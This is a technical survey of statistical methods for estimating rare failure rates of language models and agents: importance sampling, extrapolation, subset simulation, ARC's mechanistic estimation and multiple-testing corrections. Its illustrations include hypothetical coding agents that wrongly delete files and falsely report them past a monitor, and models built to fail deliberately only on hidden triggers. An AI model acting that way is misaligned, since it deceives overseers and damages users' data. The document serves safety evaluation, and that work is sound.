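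On a fixed input, a model's failure rate μ is the total probability of all the outputs that count as failures. Let p(y) be the probability that the model under test produces output y, and let F(y) be 1 if y is a failure and 0 if it is not. Let q(y) be the probability that another model, the proposal, produces the same output. Multiplying and dividing by q(y) leaves the sum unchanged:

μ = Σ p(y) F(y) = Σ q(y) × [p(y) / q(y)] × F(y).

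The right-hand side is an average over outputs from the proposal, in which each failure counts for its importance weight, w(y) = p(y)/q(y). Importance sampling therefore draws N outputs from the proposal, adds up the weights of the failures and divides by N. This estimate is unbiased, meaning that its average over many repetitions is μ, as long as the proposal can produce every failure that the model under test can. If q(y) is zero for some failure, the estimate leaves that failure out.

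Suppose only two outputs are possible, a failure and a success. The model under test fails with probability 0.0001 and the proposal with probability 0.5, so a failure has a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002. A success has a weight of 1.9998 but adds nothing to the estimate, because F is zero for a success. A sample of 1,000 outputs from the proposal contains about 500 failures, which gives an estimate of 500 × 0.0002/1,000 = 0.0001. The standard error is about 3% of the estimate, and direct sampling would need ten million outputs for the same precision.

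The example is circular because the weight already contains the failure rate the developer wants to know. Real failures can take too many forms for anyone to add up p(y) over all of them. But the probability of any single output is the product of its token probabilities, so a developer with access to both models can calculate that output's weight exactly.

The variety of forms also makes importance sampling risky. Suppose a coding agent destroys a folder in 100 outputs per million, 20 times by deleting it and 80 times by overwriting it. The proposal deletes the folder in half its outputs but overwrites it in only one in 10,000. A deletion has a weight of 0.00004 and an overwrite has a weight of 0.8. The table shows what happens with 1,000 outputs from the proposal.

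| Overwrites in the sample | Chance | Estimated failures per million |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 20 |
| 1 | 9% | 820 |
| 2 or more | 0.5% | 1,620 or more |

The estimates correctly average 100, but each one is at least five times too low or eight times too high. If the proposal never overwrote the folder, the estimate would stay near 20 no matter how many outputs the developer drew.

Yang and colleagues split the variance of the estimate into two parts:

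Var(estimate) = (μ²/N) × [(1 − r)/r + χ²/r].

The proposal's failure rate is r, and χ² measures how much its mix of failures differs from that of the model under test. χ² is zero if the proposal raises the probability of every failure by the same factor. In the folder example, the first term in the brackets is about 1 and the second is about 6,400. The proposal fails 5,000 times as often as the model under test, yet matching the precision of direct sampling takes 64% as many outputs.

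A common check is the effective sample size, which is (Σw)²/Σw² for failures with weights w. If the sample contains 500 deletions and no overwrites, all the weights are equal and the effective sample size is 500, the maximum, even though the estimate misses 80% of the failure rate. Adding a single overwrite cuts the effective sample size to about 1.05. Yang and colleagues use this measure only as rough feedback because it can't detect forms of failure that haven't appeared in the sample.

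Reichherzer and colleagues ran into the problem when they tested increasingly strong proposals on 35 failure rates. At one setting, the median estimate was off by a factor of 1.33, but one estimate was 283 times too low. At a slightly weaker setting, a single output had supplied 99.1% of the estimate for that same failure rate, and that output was missing from the stronger proposal's sample.

### How the methods differ

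The 2026 methods differ in how they make failures common, what access to the model they need, and how they estimate the original model's failure rate.

| Method | How it raises the failure rate | What it needs | How it returns to the original rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence-level sampling (Dorman and colleagues, February) | Favours outputs with extreme scores | Outputs, and a score that changes gradually | Reweighting |
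| Steered proposals (*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, April) | Shifts the model's internal activations | The model's weights, and examples of the behaviour | Reweighting |
| Logit-path extrapolation (May) | Blends in a less safe variant | Token probabilities from both models | A line through several measured rates |
| Iterative Unalignment (Yang and colleagues, September) | Trains a copy of the model | The model's weights, and a score to train on | Reweighting |
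| ALE (Reichherzer and colleagues, October) | Reverses the effect of fine-tuning | Token probabilities from before and after fine-tuning | A rate and a slope from one sample |

Only Dorman and colleagues' method works with outputs alone, so outsiders could in principle apply it to a commercial model. If φ(y) is a score for a complete output, they sample from a distribution proportional to

e^(−λφ(y)) × p(y),

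where λ controls how strongly the sampling favours extreme scores. Their program cuts the current text at a random point, has the model write a new ending, and then accepts or rejects the new version with a probability that depends on the score. It combines samples from several values of λ to reconstruct the original distribution.

The researchers tested their method on TinyStories-8M, a small language model trained on children's stories, to estimate how often it writes text that is very hard to read. When each method used about 400 million tokens, theirs estimated probabilities orders of magnitude smaller than direct sampling could detect. Doubling the length of the runs changed some of the smallest estimates by nearly 100%, so those are probably accurate only to within an order of magnitude.

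*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* reports ordinary safety tests of five open models on 313 harmful requests. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose its most probable token, it answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. With 10,000 random outputs per request, it answered 74.0% harmfully at least once. To estimate the small probabilities of harmful answers, the researchers shifted the model's activations to make such answers more likely, then blended the shifted model with the original so that every output remained possible. They chose the strength of the shift using a tenth of the requests. The estimates matched direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer outputs, and 500 outputs were enough to estimate probabilities around one in 10,000.

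The evidence is weakest at the lowest rates. The reference counts came from 10,000 outputs per request, and the comparison left out requests for which none of those outputs was harmful. At a true rate of one in 10,000, this excludes 37% of requests, and the counts for the rest overstate the true rate by 58% on average. The paper also lists an estimate of five in a trillion for one request, which is too low to check by counting any feasible number of outputs.

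Yang and colleagues chose simpler failures so that they could check much smaller probabilities. In most of their 319 events, a particular token appeared, and they could calculate its true probability accurately even at one in a billion. Iterative Unalignment trains a copy of the model to raise a guide score, such as the average log-probability of that token. It penalizes the copy for departing from the original model, which discourages the copy from producing only a few forms of the event. The method adjusts this penalty as the importance weights become more or less uneven.

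The method needed about 1,100 outputs to estimate the probability of an event in 50-token outputs from GPT-2 Small to within a factor of ten 95% of the time, for events with probabilities between one in 100 million and one in ten million. Direct sampling needed about 92 million outputs and about 950 times as much computation, even counting the computation used to train the copy. In a comparison with Dorman and colleagues' sequence-level sampling on five events, the method came within a factor of 1.6 of every true probability. Sequence-level sampling had a somewhat larger computing budget but found only the two most common events, missing the three with probabilities below one in 100,000. However, Yang and colleagues did not tune sequence-level sampling for each event.

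Long outputs are a problem for all reweighting, because an importance weight is a product of one ratio per token. If each ratio is 5% too high, the weight is 11 times too high after 50 tokens and more than 10²¹ times too high after 1,000. An agent that works for an hour writes far more than 1,000 tokens. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) avoids a separate proposal by sampling only from the original model and giving more of the budget to promising partial outputs. This approach is related to the splitting methods in the next section.

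### Extrapolating instead of reweighting

Fine-tuning changes a model's token probabilities, and a developer can amplify that change to see its effects. *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* (2025), from the interpretability company Goodfire, tested this on a small Llama model fine-tuned on medical advice, 5% of it bad. The model gave harmful answers to unrelated questions in about one output in 10,000, and amplification raised the rate to one in 30. Goodfire warned that the amplified rate doesn't measure how common a behaviour is without amplification.

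Logit-path extrapolation estimates a model's failure rate from the rates of several variants that fail more often. Two researchers, one at MIT and one at Goodfire, blended Qwen3-4B with a variant that no longer refused requests, and measured how often each blend complied with a harmful request. Below a compliance rate of 50%, the logarithm of the rate changed roughly linearly with the variant's share of the blend. They fitted a line and extended it to estimate the original model's compliance rate.

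Their test used requests that Qwen3-4B had refused 100 times in a row. The goal was to distinguish requests the model would accept at least once in 100,000 outputs from those it never would. The method matched direct sampling while using up to 30 times fewer outputs. But the test measured only whether the estimates ranked the requests correctly, so a method that overestimated every rate a hundredfold would have scored just as well. The method also beat importance sampling, although that comparison used the less safe variant as the proposal without tuning it.

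### ALE step by step

ALE, short for Amplify, Locate, Estimate, needs only one labelled sample. Let M be the model before a safety fine-tune and N the model after it. For a possible next token u after the text c, Reichherzer and colleagues define

d(u | c) = log p_M(u | c) − log p_N(u | c),

log p_α(u | c) = log p_M(u | c) + α × d(u | c) − log Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Setting α to −1 gives N and setting it to 0 gives M. Positive values go beyond M, further away from the safe model, and should make the failure more common. P(α) is the failure rate at a given α.

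The next step is to find a good value of α at which to measure. If α is too low, the sample contains few failures. If it is too high, nearly every output fails and the failure rate levels off, so its slope says little about lower values. ALE draws unlabelled outputs at many values of α and measures how far each distribution has moved from M:

D(α) = the average of log[p_α(y) / p_M(y)] over outputs y drawn at α.

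If only the share of outputs that fail changed, D would depend only on that share and would level off at log(1/P(0)). ALE assumes this is approximately true, converts D into a rough failure rate, and chooses α*, the upper end of the range of α over which the logarithm of that rate rises linearly. The assumption is crude, but it affects only the choice of α*.

ALE then draws 1,024 new outputs at α* and labels them. The share of failures gives one point on the line, and the token probabilities of those failures give its slope. To see why, write the failure rate as the sum of p_α(y) over all failures. The derivative of p_α(y) with respect to α is p_α(y) × G(y), where G(y) is the derivative of log p_α(y). Dividing the sum of these derivatives by P(α) gives

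slope of log P(α) = Σ [p_α(y) / P(α)] × G(y), summed over failures.

The factor in brackets is the probability of y given that the output is a failure, so the slope is simply the average of G(y) over failures. For each output, G(y) adds up, token by token, the value of d for the chosen token minus the average of d over all possible next tokens. With m failures among n outputs and an average of s, the estimate at any target value β is

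P(β) ≈ (m/n) × exp((β − α*) × s).

In the earlier task of comparing secret codes, α* was 4.5 and 124 of the 1,024 outputs (12.1%) failed. If s were 1.5, the estimates would be 142 failures per million for M and 32 per million for N. An error of 0.1 in s would change the estimate for N by a factor of 1.7, because N is 5.5 units away from α*. The estimate also assumes that the line stays straight over that distance. Reweighting the same 1,024 outputs provides a check without this assumption.

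Reichherzer and colleagues compared ALE's estimates with direct counts for 41 failure rates in versions of Qwen3-8B, 29 on tasks with one-line answers and 12 on tasks requiring complete functions. The estimates were within a factor of three of the count in 37 cases, and the method worked for rates down to about one in 100,000. For the one-line tasks, choosing α* required about 2,600 unlabelled outputs in addition to each labelled sample of about 1,000, so ALE reduces labelling more than computing.

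Two choices make the result look slightly better than it is. Each of the 41 rates had at least five failures in its direct count, so the test excludes the rarest failures, for which a method like ALE would be most useful. ALE also gives no estimate when more than half of the labelled sample fails. The researchers added this rule after finding a pair of models for which the estimates would have been 11 and 71 times too high. Counting those two estimates as misses makes the result 37 out of 43.

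On the one-line tasks, the typical ALE estimate was off by a factor of 1.36. Importance sampling with a labelled pilot test to choose the proposal was typically off by a factor of 1.19, but it needed nearly four times as many labels. Fitting a line to four values of α used the same total number of labels as ALE. On the 32 rates that both methods could estimate, the line fit was typically off by a factor of 2.11, compared with 1.35 for ALE.

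### When a failure takes several forms

The one-line tasks are easy because each has essentially one way to fail. The complete functions can fail in several ways, and amplification did not always reproduce the ones that mattered. The table shows six of the 12 rates. The last three columns show each estimate divided by the direct count, so 1 is a perfect match.

| Failures per million | Share of counted failures also seen under amplification | ALE extrapolation | ALE reweighting | Reweighting after a labelled pilot |
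|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 0% | 1.31 | 0.013 | 0.016 |
| 100 | 0% | 0.86 | 11 | 0.39 |
| 80 | 12% | 0.12 | 0.041 | 0.055 |
| 1,100 | 61% | 1.26 | 4.56 | 1.58 |
| 3,900 | 90% | 5.03 | 1.32 | 1.55 |
| 190 | 97% | 1.88 | 1.08 | 0.70 |

Reweighting works well when the amplified model produces nearly all the forms of failure that the original does, but it can be badly wrong when it doesn't. For the rate of 120 per million, both reweighted estimates were more than 60 times too low. They also nearly agreed, so agreement between two such estimates is weak evidence that they are accurate. A large gap between the reweighted and extrapolated estimates is a more useful warning, and a developer can see it without a direct count. The share in the second column is known only after a direct count, which requires many samples. That share may also understate how similar the failures were, because two programs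 count as the same only if they match line for line apart from spacing.

Extrapolation was closer in the first four rows, but some of that may be luck. The rates of 100 and 80 per million come from the earlier file-reading task, in which all 13 failing programs mishandled an error message. The fine-tuning had taught the model a safe way to read the file, so reversing the fine-tuning mainly brings back the unsafe way. The extrapolation was probably based on a different failure from the one in the direct counts. It came within 14% of one count and was eight times too low for the other.

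Extrapolation would also fail on the folder example. Nearly all the failures in the amplified sample are deletions, so the slope measures how quickly deletions become rare. If their rate follows a straight line, the estimate for the original model is about 20 failures per million, which leaves out the 80 overwrites per million, as reweighting did.

### Amplifying a combined failure

A combined failure can be rare because one of its properties is rare, because the others seldom accompany it, or both. For two properties A and B, the joint rate is P(A) × P(B | A), so as α changes,

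slope of log P(A and B) = slope of log P(A) + slope of log P(B | A).

Amplifying A helps only if B still occurs with it. Suppose a proposal makes wrong deletions occur in half of all outputs and leaves the chance of a false report after a deletion unchanged. If that chance is 50%, a sample of 1,000 outputs contains about 250 combined failures. If it is 0.1%, the sample has a 61% chance of containing none. Amplification could also lower the chance of a false report, if it produces an agent that deletes recklessly but reports its deletions truthfully. Or it could make the deletions so obvious that a monitor catches all of them, leaving no missed deletions to count.

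The formulas do not require the properties to be independent, or even separate. A developer can label each output by whether it shows the whole combination, then average G(y) over the outputs that do. This is safer than multiplying separate estimates for each property, which assumes the properties are independent. Reichherzer and colleagues did something similar in the file-reading task, where a program counted as a failure only if it worked correctly but failed the security test. Too much amplification could make such failures rarer by breaking the programs, even while it made insecure code more common.

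Combined failures also leave fewer cases from which to estimate the slope. If only 12 of the 124 failures in the secret-code sample had shown a second fault, the standard error of the slope would be about three times as large. If the scores have a standard deviation of 1, being off by one standard error in the slope would then change the estimate for N by a factor of about 5, compared with 1.6 for the single fault.

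Yang and colleagues measured how much harder combinations are to estimate, using sets of three words that all had to appear in a ten-token output. When the words had to appear in a fixed order, direct sampling needed 1,020 times as many outputs as Iterative Unalignment for a combination with a probability of about six in a million. When any order counted, the proposal had to cover all six possible orders, and direct sampling needed only 196 times as many outputs for a combination with a probability of about four in a million. Including training, the advantage for the rarest combinations fell to 35-fold and 11-fold, and direct sampling was far more efficient for the most common ones. In a preliminary test, Yang and colleagues also trained a proposal to produce one word and used it to estimate events that required other words as well. The errors grew as they added words.

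Amplifying the model may not help at all when the common cause is in the inputs. In the earlier coding-agent example, one task in 10,000 has a hidden condition that gives each of three faults a 50% chance. Suppose a proposal raises the rate of wrong deletions to 50% in every task and leaves the other two faults alone. Wrong deletions become 500 times as common, but tasks with all three faults rise only from 12.5 to about 13 per million, because nearly all of them come from tasks with the hidden condition, where deletions already occurred half the time.

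Importance sampling on the inputs works much better here. If the developer suspects that very long tasks are the cause and makes them half of the test, each failure on a long task gets a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002. A test of 1,000 tasks then contains about 62 cases with all three faults, which gives an estimate of about 12.5 per million without altering the model. This requires the developer to think of testing very long tasks and to know how common they are in deployment.

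## Estimating a rare failure as a chain of less rare events

A developer can estimate a joint rate by measuring two higher rates in separate tests, because P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B | A). If one output in 1,000 contains a wrong deletion, and one wrong deletion in 1,000 comes with a false report, the joint rate is one in a million. Five million ordinary outputs would contain about five combined failures, so a rate estimated directly from them would have a relative standard error of about 45%.

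Estimating the failure rate in two stages gives the same precision with 20,000 outputs. In the first stage, 10,000 ordinary outputs contain about ten wrong deletions. In the second, 10,000 outputs that all contain a wrong deletion include about ten false reports. Each estimated rate has a relative standard error of about 32%, and the relative standard error of their product is about 45%.

Collecting 10,000 outputs with a wrong deletion from ordinary outputs would take ten million outputs, twice as many as the direct test. This method saves work only if the developer has an easier way to get such outputs, and only if they occur in the same mix of circumstances as natural ones. When A is a property of the input, such as an unusually long task, the developer can pick such tasks from usage logs without running the model. When A happens partway through a task, the developer can save the state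 of the agent and its files after each wrong deletion, then run the agent from that point many times.

### The bias from forcing the first event

Causing wrong deletions artificially can give a misleading estimate of how often the agent reports them falsely, because that rate can depend on what caused the deletion. Suppose nine in ten natural wrong deletions come from a mistyped folder name, and the agent always admits these. The rest happen because the agent loses track of its earlier steps, and 1% of those come with a false report.

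| Source of the wrong deletions | False reports among them | Estimated joint rate, per million outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Natural mix | 0.1% | 1 |
| Tester inserts a mistyped folder name | 0% | 0 |
| Tester uses only tasks on which the agent loses track | 1% | 10 |

Reweighting could correct the last row but, as in the folder example, not the middle one.

Saved states avoid this bias, but a small number of them can still mislead. In the earlier example of a coding agent with a hidden condition, the chain for all three faults is

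0.1% × 2.6% × 48% = about 12.5 per million.

If the faults were independent, every factor would be 0.1%, so factors that rise along the chain are evidence of a common cause. But the hidden condition is present in only 5% of wrong deletions. If a developer saves ten wrong deletions, there is a 60% chance that none has the condition. Running a thousand continuations from each would then estimate the second factor at about 0.1% instead of its true value of 2.6%. To reduce the chance of missing the condition to 5%, the developer would have to save 59 wrong deletions, which means running about 59,000 tasks.

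### Subset simulation

In 2001 the engineers Siu-Kui Au and James Beck published a method, subset simulation, that builds such a chain automatically. It needs a score that rises as an output gets closer to the failure. A typical version works like this:

1. Run the model on 1,000 random inputs and score the outputs.
2. Set a level at the score that the top 100 outputs reach, and keep those 100 as survivors.
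3. Make small random changes to the survivors' inputs and run the model on the results, nine times per survivor. If a change takes the score below the level, keep the previous input instead. This brings the set back to 1,000.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until at least 100 of the 1,000 outputs are failures.
5. If this took k levels and the last set contains n failures, estimate the failure rate as 0.1ᵏ × n/1,000.

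Step 3 also sometimes rejects changes that would make an input less likely. With these rejections and enough changes, the set passed to the next stage resembles what the developer would get by drawing inputs from the original distribution and keeping only those above the level.

In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) used subset simulation to estimate how often models write extremely long responses. The table shows their run on Claude Sonnet 4.6 at medium reasoning effort, in which they defined a failure as a response of at least 6,000 tokens.

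| Set of 1,000 responses | New runs | Result | Estimated share of all prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | Top 100 have at least 492 tokens | 10% |
| 2 | 900 | Top 100 have at least 1,022 tokens | 1% |
| 3 | 900 | Top 100 have at least 2,243 tokens | 0.1% |
| 4 | 900 | 233 have at least 6,000 tokens | 0.0233% |

The 3,700 runs give an estimate of 233 failures per million prompts. Direct sampling with 3,700 prompts would find fewer than one failure on average. If the responses within each set were independent, the standard error would be about 17%, and direct sampling would need about 140,000 prompts to match it. The actual standard error is larger because each later set descends from only 100 survivors.

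The advantage of subset simulation over direct sampling grows as failures become rarer. *SCARCE* (Wang, Dong et al., 2026) compares the number of runs each method needs at a failure rate of one in 100,000. Direct sampling needs about ten million runs for a relative standard error of 10%, while subset simulation with 20,000 runs per level needs about 100,000 in total. If the failure were ten times rarer, direct sampling would need ten times as many runs, while subset simulation would need only one more level, or 20,000 more runs.

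### Adapting the method to AI models

RARETRAP, Eshra and colleagues' method, needs only prompts and responses, so it works on commercial models whose internals are secret. They used it to test ten open models and two commercial ones for very long responses, and the open models also for endless repetition. In 16 of the 40 tests on open models, the failure was so common that the first 200 prompts were enough. The other tests took between 1,900 and 3,700 runs.

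The prompts came from an artificial distribution that a small second model helped to define. On the same prompts, the share of responses with at least 20,000 tokens ranged from 0.13% to 100% across the open models. Using a different second model changed some estimates nearly 60-fold. Eshra and colleagues therefore present the rates as a way to compare models under fixed conditions, not as forecasts for deployment. They checked four estimates against direct sampling, and in each case the average of five runs fell within the 95% interval. They make no claim about accuracy at much lower rates.

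One of their results looks like a combined failure. In nearly every GPT-5.4 response that reached the length limit, hidden reasoning had used up all the tokens, so the user would have waited for the longest possible response and received no text.

Length is a convenient score because it rises gradually. Many failures have no such measure, and SCARCE is an attempt to build one from a model's internal activations by comparing each case with labelled examples of failures and harmless cases. Wang and colleagues first tested it on a classifier of handwritten digits, counting how often small random changes to an image changed the answer. The true rate averaged 0.403%. With their best score, the estimate was off by about 0.001 percentage points per image, compared with 0.57 for ordinary subset simulation, which put the average rate at 0.96%. They attribute the overestimate to a badly set threshold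 in the ordinary version, so the 500-fold difference is weaker evidence about subset simulation in general. A rate of 0.4% is also easy to measure directly.

Their second test concerned unsafe responses from Llama-3.1-8B. In conversations with adversarial users, 5% to 25% of responses were unsafe, depending on the stage of the conversation. Wang and colleagues multiplied these rates by an assumed share of adversarial users, such as one in 1,000, to get the rate for all users. The failure was therefore rare only because they assumed that the first of the two events in the chain, a user being adversarial, was rare.

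SCARCE's estimates differed from the reference rates by 2.6% on average, but the reference rates were uncertain by about 28% either way. The method relies on a correction factor calculated from labelled data. On a second kind of adversarial conversation, the original factor gave an error of about 42%, and a new factor reduced it to 2.9%. A developer with enough labelled failures to calculate the factor may already be able to estimate the failure rate without SCARCE.

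Liu and colleagues' Weighted Ensemble method builds the chain within a single prompt. It starts many outputs, pauses them at checkpoints, and groups them by how likely they seem to end in failure. For example, if 10 of 1,000 partial outputs seem likely to fail and together carry 1% of the total weight, the method might continue with 500 copies of those, each with a weight of 0.002%, and 500 of the others, each with a weight of 0.198%. The final estimate is the total weight of the outputs that fail. Copying never changes a group's total weight, so the estimate is correct on average however badly the method chooses the groups.

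The weights also stay valid if the developer later changes the definition of failure. Liu and colleagues generated stories with one toxicity threshold, then lowered the threshold so that about seven times as many stories counted as failures. Estimates from the same stories were typically within about 2% of the new rate, while two methods that sample from a proposal gave estimates about 60% too low. Reusing the weights could help estimate the rate of a combination that nobody thought of before the test, although outputs selected for toxicity won't necessarily contain more cases of an unrelated fault.

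### When the score points the wrong way

Subset simulation discards everything below each level, so it misses any failure with a low score. Suppose that in every million tasks, a coding agent makes ten wrong deletions that a monitor misses, and the developer uses the number of deleted files as the score. If nine of the ten are small deletions that fall outside the top 10% of scores, the first level removes them. The estimate will be about one per million, and more runs will not correct it.

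Weighted Ensemble keeps some low-scoring outputs, so a poorly chosen score makes its estimates noisy instead of biased. Liu and colleagues measured this with a small story-writing model that gave a toxic continuation of one prompt in about 12 outputs per million. An efficiency of 2 in the table means the method needed half as many outputs as direct sampling.

| What guided the grouping | Efficiency | Runs with an estimate of zero |
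|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random groups) | 0.18 | 91% |
| Toxicity of the text so far | 0.38 | 6% |
| Internal activations, then toxicity | 1.01 to 2.16 | 3% to 9% |

In the middle row, where toxicity was the only guide, 97% of the final outputs were failures, yet the estimates were less precise than those from direct sampling. Early in a story, the toxicity of the text so far is a poor predictor of how the story will end. The method probably made many copies of a few openings that carried little weight, while most of the risk came from openings that still looked harmless.

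Even the best setting only halved the number of outputs. The average of its 40 runs was within 4% of the reference rate, partly by luck, because such an average has a standard error of about 25% and the reference rate was based on only about 13 failures. In a test on Llama-3.1-8B, where failure rates were between 0.25% and 3.8%, the method's errors were between 14% and 26%, smaller than those of the two proposal methods. At the two higher failure rates, direct sampling with the same number of outputs would have been about as precise.

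SCARCE depends just as much on its score. A score that had worked well on handwritten digits gave an average error of 56.6% on unsafe responses, compared with 2.6% for the best score.

A good score is especially hard to find for a combined failure. Counting the faults in an output doesn't work in the coding-agent example, because 99.7% of tasks have no faults and tie at zero, which leaves no way to pick out a top 10%. Eshra and colleagues warn that ties can also bias subset simulation. A usable score would have to measure something that builds up before the faults occur, such as how many of its instructions the agent has forgotten. Finding such a score requires some idea of the faults' common cause.

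### Estimating a rate without finding a failure

Every method so far has to produce at least some failures. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) wants to calculate failure rates from a model's internal workings instead. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) explains why this might be possible, using the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code for its input. Finding an input that gives a particular code is practically impossible, but the codes behave like random numbers, so the probability of any one is easy to estimate.

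In Hilton's example, analysis of a model shows that it will do something catastrophic if three particular neurons are active at once. One can estimate how often this happens by estimating how often each neuron is active and multiplying the rates, without ever finding an input that activates all three. This relies on what ARC calls the presumption of independence, which treats parts of the model as independent unless the model's structure gives a reason not to. For 20 features that are each active on 1% of inputs, the presumption gives a joint rate of 10⁻⁴⁰.

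Finding those reasons is the hard part. Suppose a network computes the same complicated yes-or-no answer in two different layers, then checks whether the two answers agree. They always will, but a method that analyses one layer at a time may not keep the information about how the first answer was computed. It may then model the two answers as independent coin tosses and estimate that they agree only half the time.

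Wu and Hilton ran the first experiments, on language models with one, two and four layers. Each method had to estimate how often a given token would be the model's top choice on inputs of randomly drawn tokens. The true probabilities were between one in a billion and one in 100,000. The researchers measured them with about 4.3 billion runs per model and type of input, but allowed each method only about 65,000.

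Two of the methods used importance sampling on the inputs. One adjusted the probability of each input token separately, and the other accounted for interactions between tokens. The other two extrapolated from the model's activations. The simpler one fitted a normal curve to the gap between the target token's score and the highest score. The other, quadratic logit decomposition, split each final activation into two uncorrelated parts and combined every first part with every second part, as if the parts were independent. 65,000 real activations can yield about 4.3 billion artificial ones this way.

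Both importance-sampling methods beat quadratic logit decomposition, which beat the normal curve. The normal curve was barely better than guessing the same number for every token. ARC's idea improved on direct sampling but did worse than methods that search for failures.

### How to score an estimate

The ranking depends partly on how one penalises errors. For a true probability p and an estimate e, Wu and Hilton used the loss

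p/e − ln(p/e) − 1.

An estimate ten times too low costs 6.7, and one ten times too high costs 1.4. An estimate of zero costs infinity, so they first adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities. In July 2026 Parulekar and Liu objected that a developer would not have those probabilities. They proposed the loss

∫ from p to e of (t − p)(t + ε)^(−α) dt,

where ε is a tiny number that keeps the loss finite when the estimate is zero. The developer chooses α. If ε is negligible, α = 2 gives Wu and Hilton's loss, and α = 1.5 penalises an estimate ten times too low exactly as much as one ten times too high.

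They also built a version of subset simulation that changes the activations in a model's last layer instead of its input. The score is the gap between the target token and its strongest competitor, so raising it leads directly to the event. On Wu and Hilton's tasks with α = 1.5, the new method did best on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied with quadratic logit decomposition on the two-layer model. With α = 2, quadratic logit decomposition did better, because it tends to overestimate and this loss penalizes underestimates heavily. Importance sampling often gave estimates of zero for the rarest tokens.

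A developer deciding whether a catastrophic failure is rare enough might sensibly prefer the method that errs on the high side. The new method also keeps the assumption of independence. It draws activations from a fitted distribution that treats their coordinates as independent once a transformation has removed their correlations. Parulekar and Liu traced some of its worst underestimates to a poor fit in the tails. In their tuning tests, replacing the heavy-tailed distribution with a normal one typically made the loss about five times as high.

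### Objections to ARC's approach

The former ARC researcher who proposed the example of untrue, unnecessary and unkind prompts doubts that the approach will become useful. One objection is that these properties are correlated in what people write, so analyzing the model can't be expected to reveal the correlation. ARC accepts this and aims only to estimate the probabilities as well as the model does. The researcher spent a year at ARC without working out what that standard means for a model that has no explicit estimate of how often it will fail.

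Another objection is that some failures can happen in too many ways to add up their probabilities. For example, suppose ChatGPT receives ten random words and writes at least 100 words in reply. Countless different stories could end with a threat to kill the user, and estimating the chance of that ending would mean accounting for all of them. ARC replies that it doesn't need precise estimates for accidents of this kind. It mainly wants to detect models that would cause a catastrophe deliberately, and it expects those to fail much more often than harmless models.

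Such a model could still fail only when it receives a signal that testers can't produce, like the prime factors of a huge number. Hilton suggests that a developer might describe a set of inputs without being able to generate any of them, and that an estimation method might work from the description. No method does this yet for a real language model, so this objection seems to me unresolved.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has since turned to simpler problems. Its *Competing with sampling* (2025) sets the goal of outperforming random sampling at understanding neural network outputs. ARC conjectures that if sampling can estimate a quantity, a method that uses the network's structure can estimate it at least as well, although someone may first have to point out that structure.

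The conjecture has had some success in untrained networks with random weights. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) studies multilayer perceptrons, a simple type of neural network. Its method passes an approximate probability distribution through the layers without running the network on any input, and is substantially more efficient than sampling for wide networks. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* is closer to the problem of combined failures. It covers problems such as how often a random candidate solution satisfies every clause of a random logical formula, and its methods are competitive with sampling.

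These results don't answer the critic's doubts about trained models. Training gives a network structure that an estimation method would have to find, and Hilton expects this to be much harder. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* proposes training a model until its estimated rate of catastrophe is acceptably low. That training could lower the estimate by exploiting the method's errors while leaving the true rate unchanged, so the method would also have to stay accurate while the model is trained against its estimates.

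## Controlling errors when many variants and properties are tested

A company that hosts 500 variants of a model and checks each for 20 faults has to judge 10,000 failure rates. It can flag a sound variant, which wastes an engineer's time, or clear a faulty one, which exposes users to the fault. With a fixed number of test outputs, making one of these mistakes less likely makes the other more likely.

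If every variant is sound and each of the 10,000 tests has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the company should expect 500 false alarms. Dependence between the tests doesn't change this average, but it can bunch the false alarms together. If all the tests always agreed, there would be no false alarms 95% of the time and 10,000 the other 5%. Tests that share inputs fall somewhere between independence and full agreement. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) gives an example in which four equally good models are compared in pairs. If the six comparisons were independent, testing each at the 5% level would give a 26% chance of finding at least one false difference, but in a simulation of the paired comparisons the chance was about 19%.

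### Limiting false alarms

The chance of at least one false alarm is the familywise error rate. The usual ways to limit it use p-values. A p-value here is the probability that a variant with the highest acceptable failure rate would fail at least as often in the test as the tested variant did. The Bonferroni correction divides the allowed error rate by the number of tests, so the company flags only p-values of at most 0.05/10,000, or five in a million. The correction works however the tests depend on one another, because the chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their chances (the union bound).

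Holm's method gives the same guarantee as Bonferroni and can flag more results. It compares the smallest of m p-values with 0.05/m, the next with 0.05/(m − 1) and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold. With 10,000 tests, the first hundred thresholds differ by only 1%, so Holm rarely flags anything that Bonferroni misses.

A few false alarms often do little harm if most flags are correct. Benjamini and Hochberg (1995), in *Controlling the False Discovery Rate*, therefore proposed limiting the expected share of flags that are false, which counts as zero when there are no flags. To keep this rate at or below q:

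1. Sort the m p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Find the largest i for which the i-th p-value is at most q × i/m.
3. Flag that result and every result with a smaller p-value.

"Controlling the False Discovery Rate" (Benjamini and Hochberg, 1995) uses the example of a trial of two heart-attack treatments with 15 comparisons. The fourth-smallest p-value, 0.0095, was for a difference in deaths. It is above the Bonferroni threshold of 0.05/15 = 0.0033 but below the Benjamini-Hochberg threshold for the fourth-smallest p-value, 0.05 × 4/15 = 0.0133. No larger p-value meets its own threshold, so three differences are significant under Bonferroni and four under Benjamini-Hochberg.

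The choice matters more when failures are rare. Suppose the company accepts a rate of up to 0.1% for each fault and draws 1,000 outputs from each variant. Of the 10,000 combinations of variant and fault, 9,900 have a rate of exactly 0.1% and the other 100 have a rate of 0.5%. The table shows typical results.

| Rule | Failures needed for a flag | Faulty combinations flagged, out of 100 | False flags |
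|---|---|---|---|
| 5% level, no correction | 4 | 74 | 187 |
| Benjamini–Hochberg, q = 5% | 7 | 24 | 0.8 |
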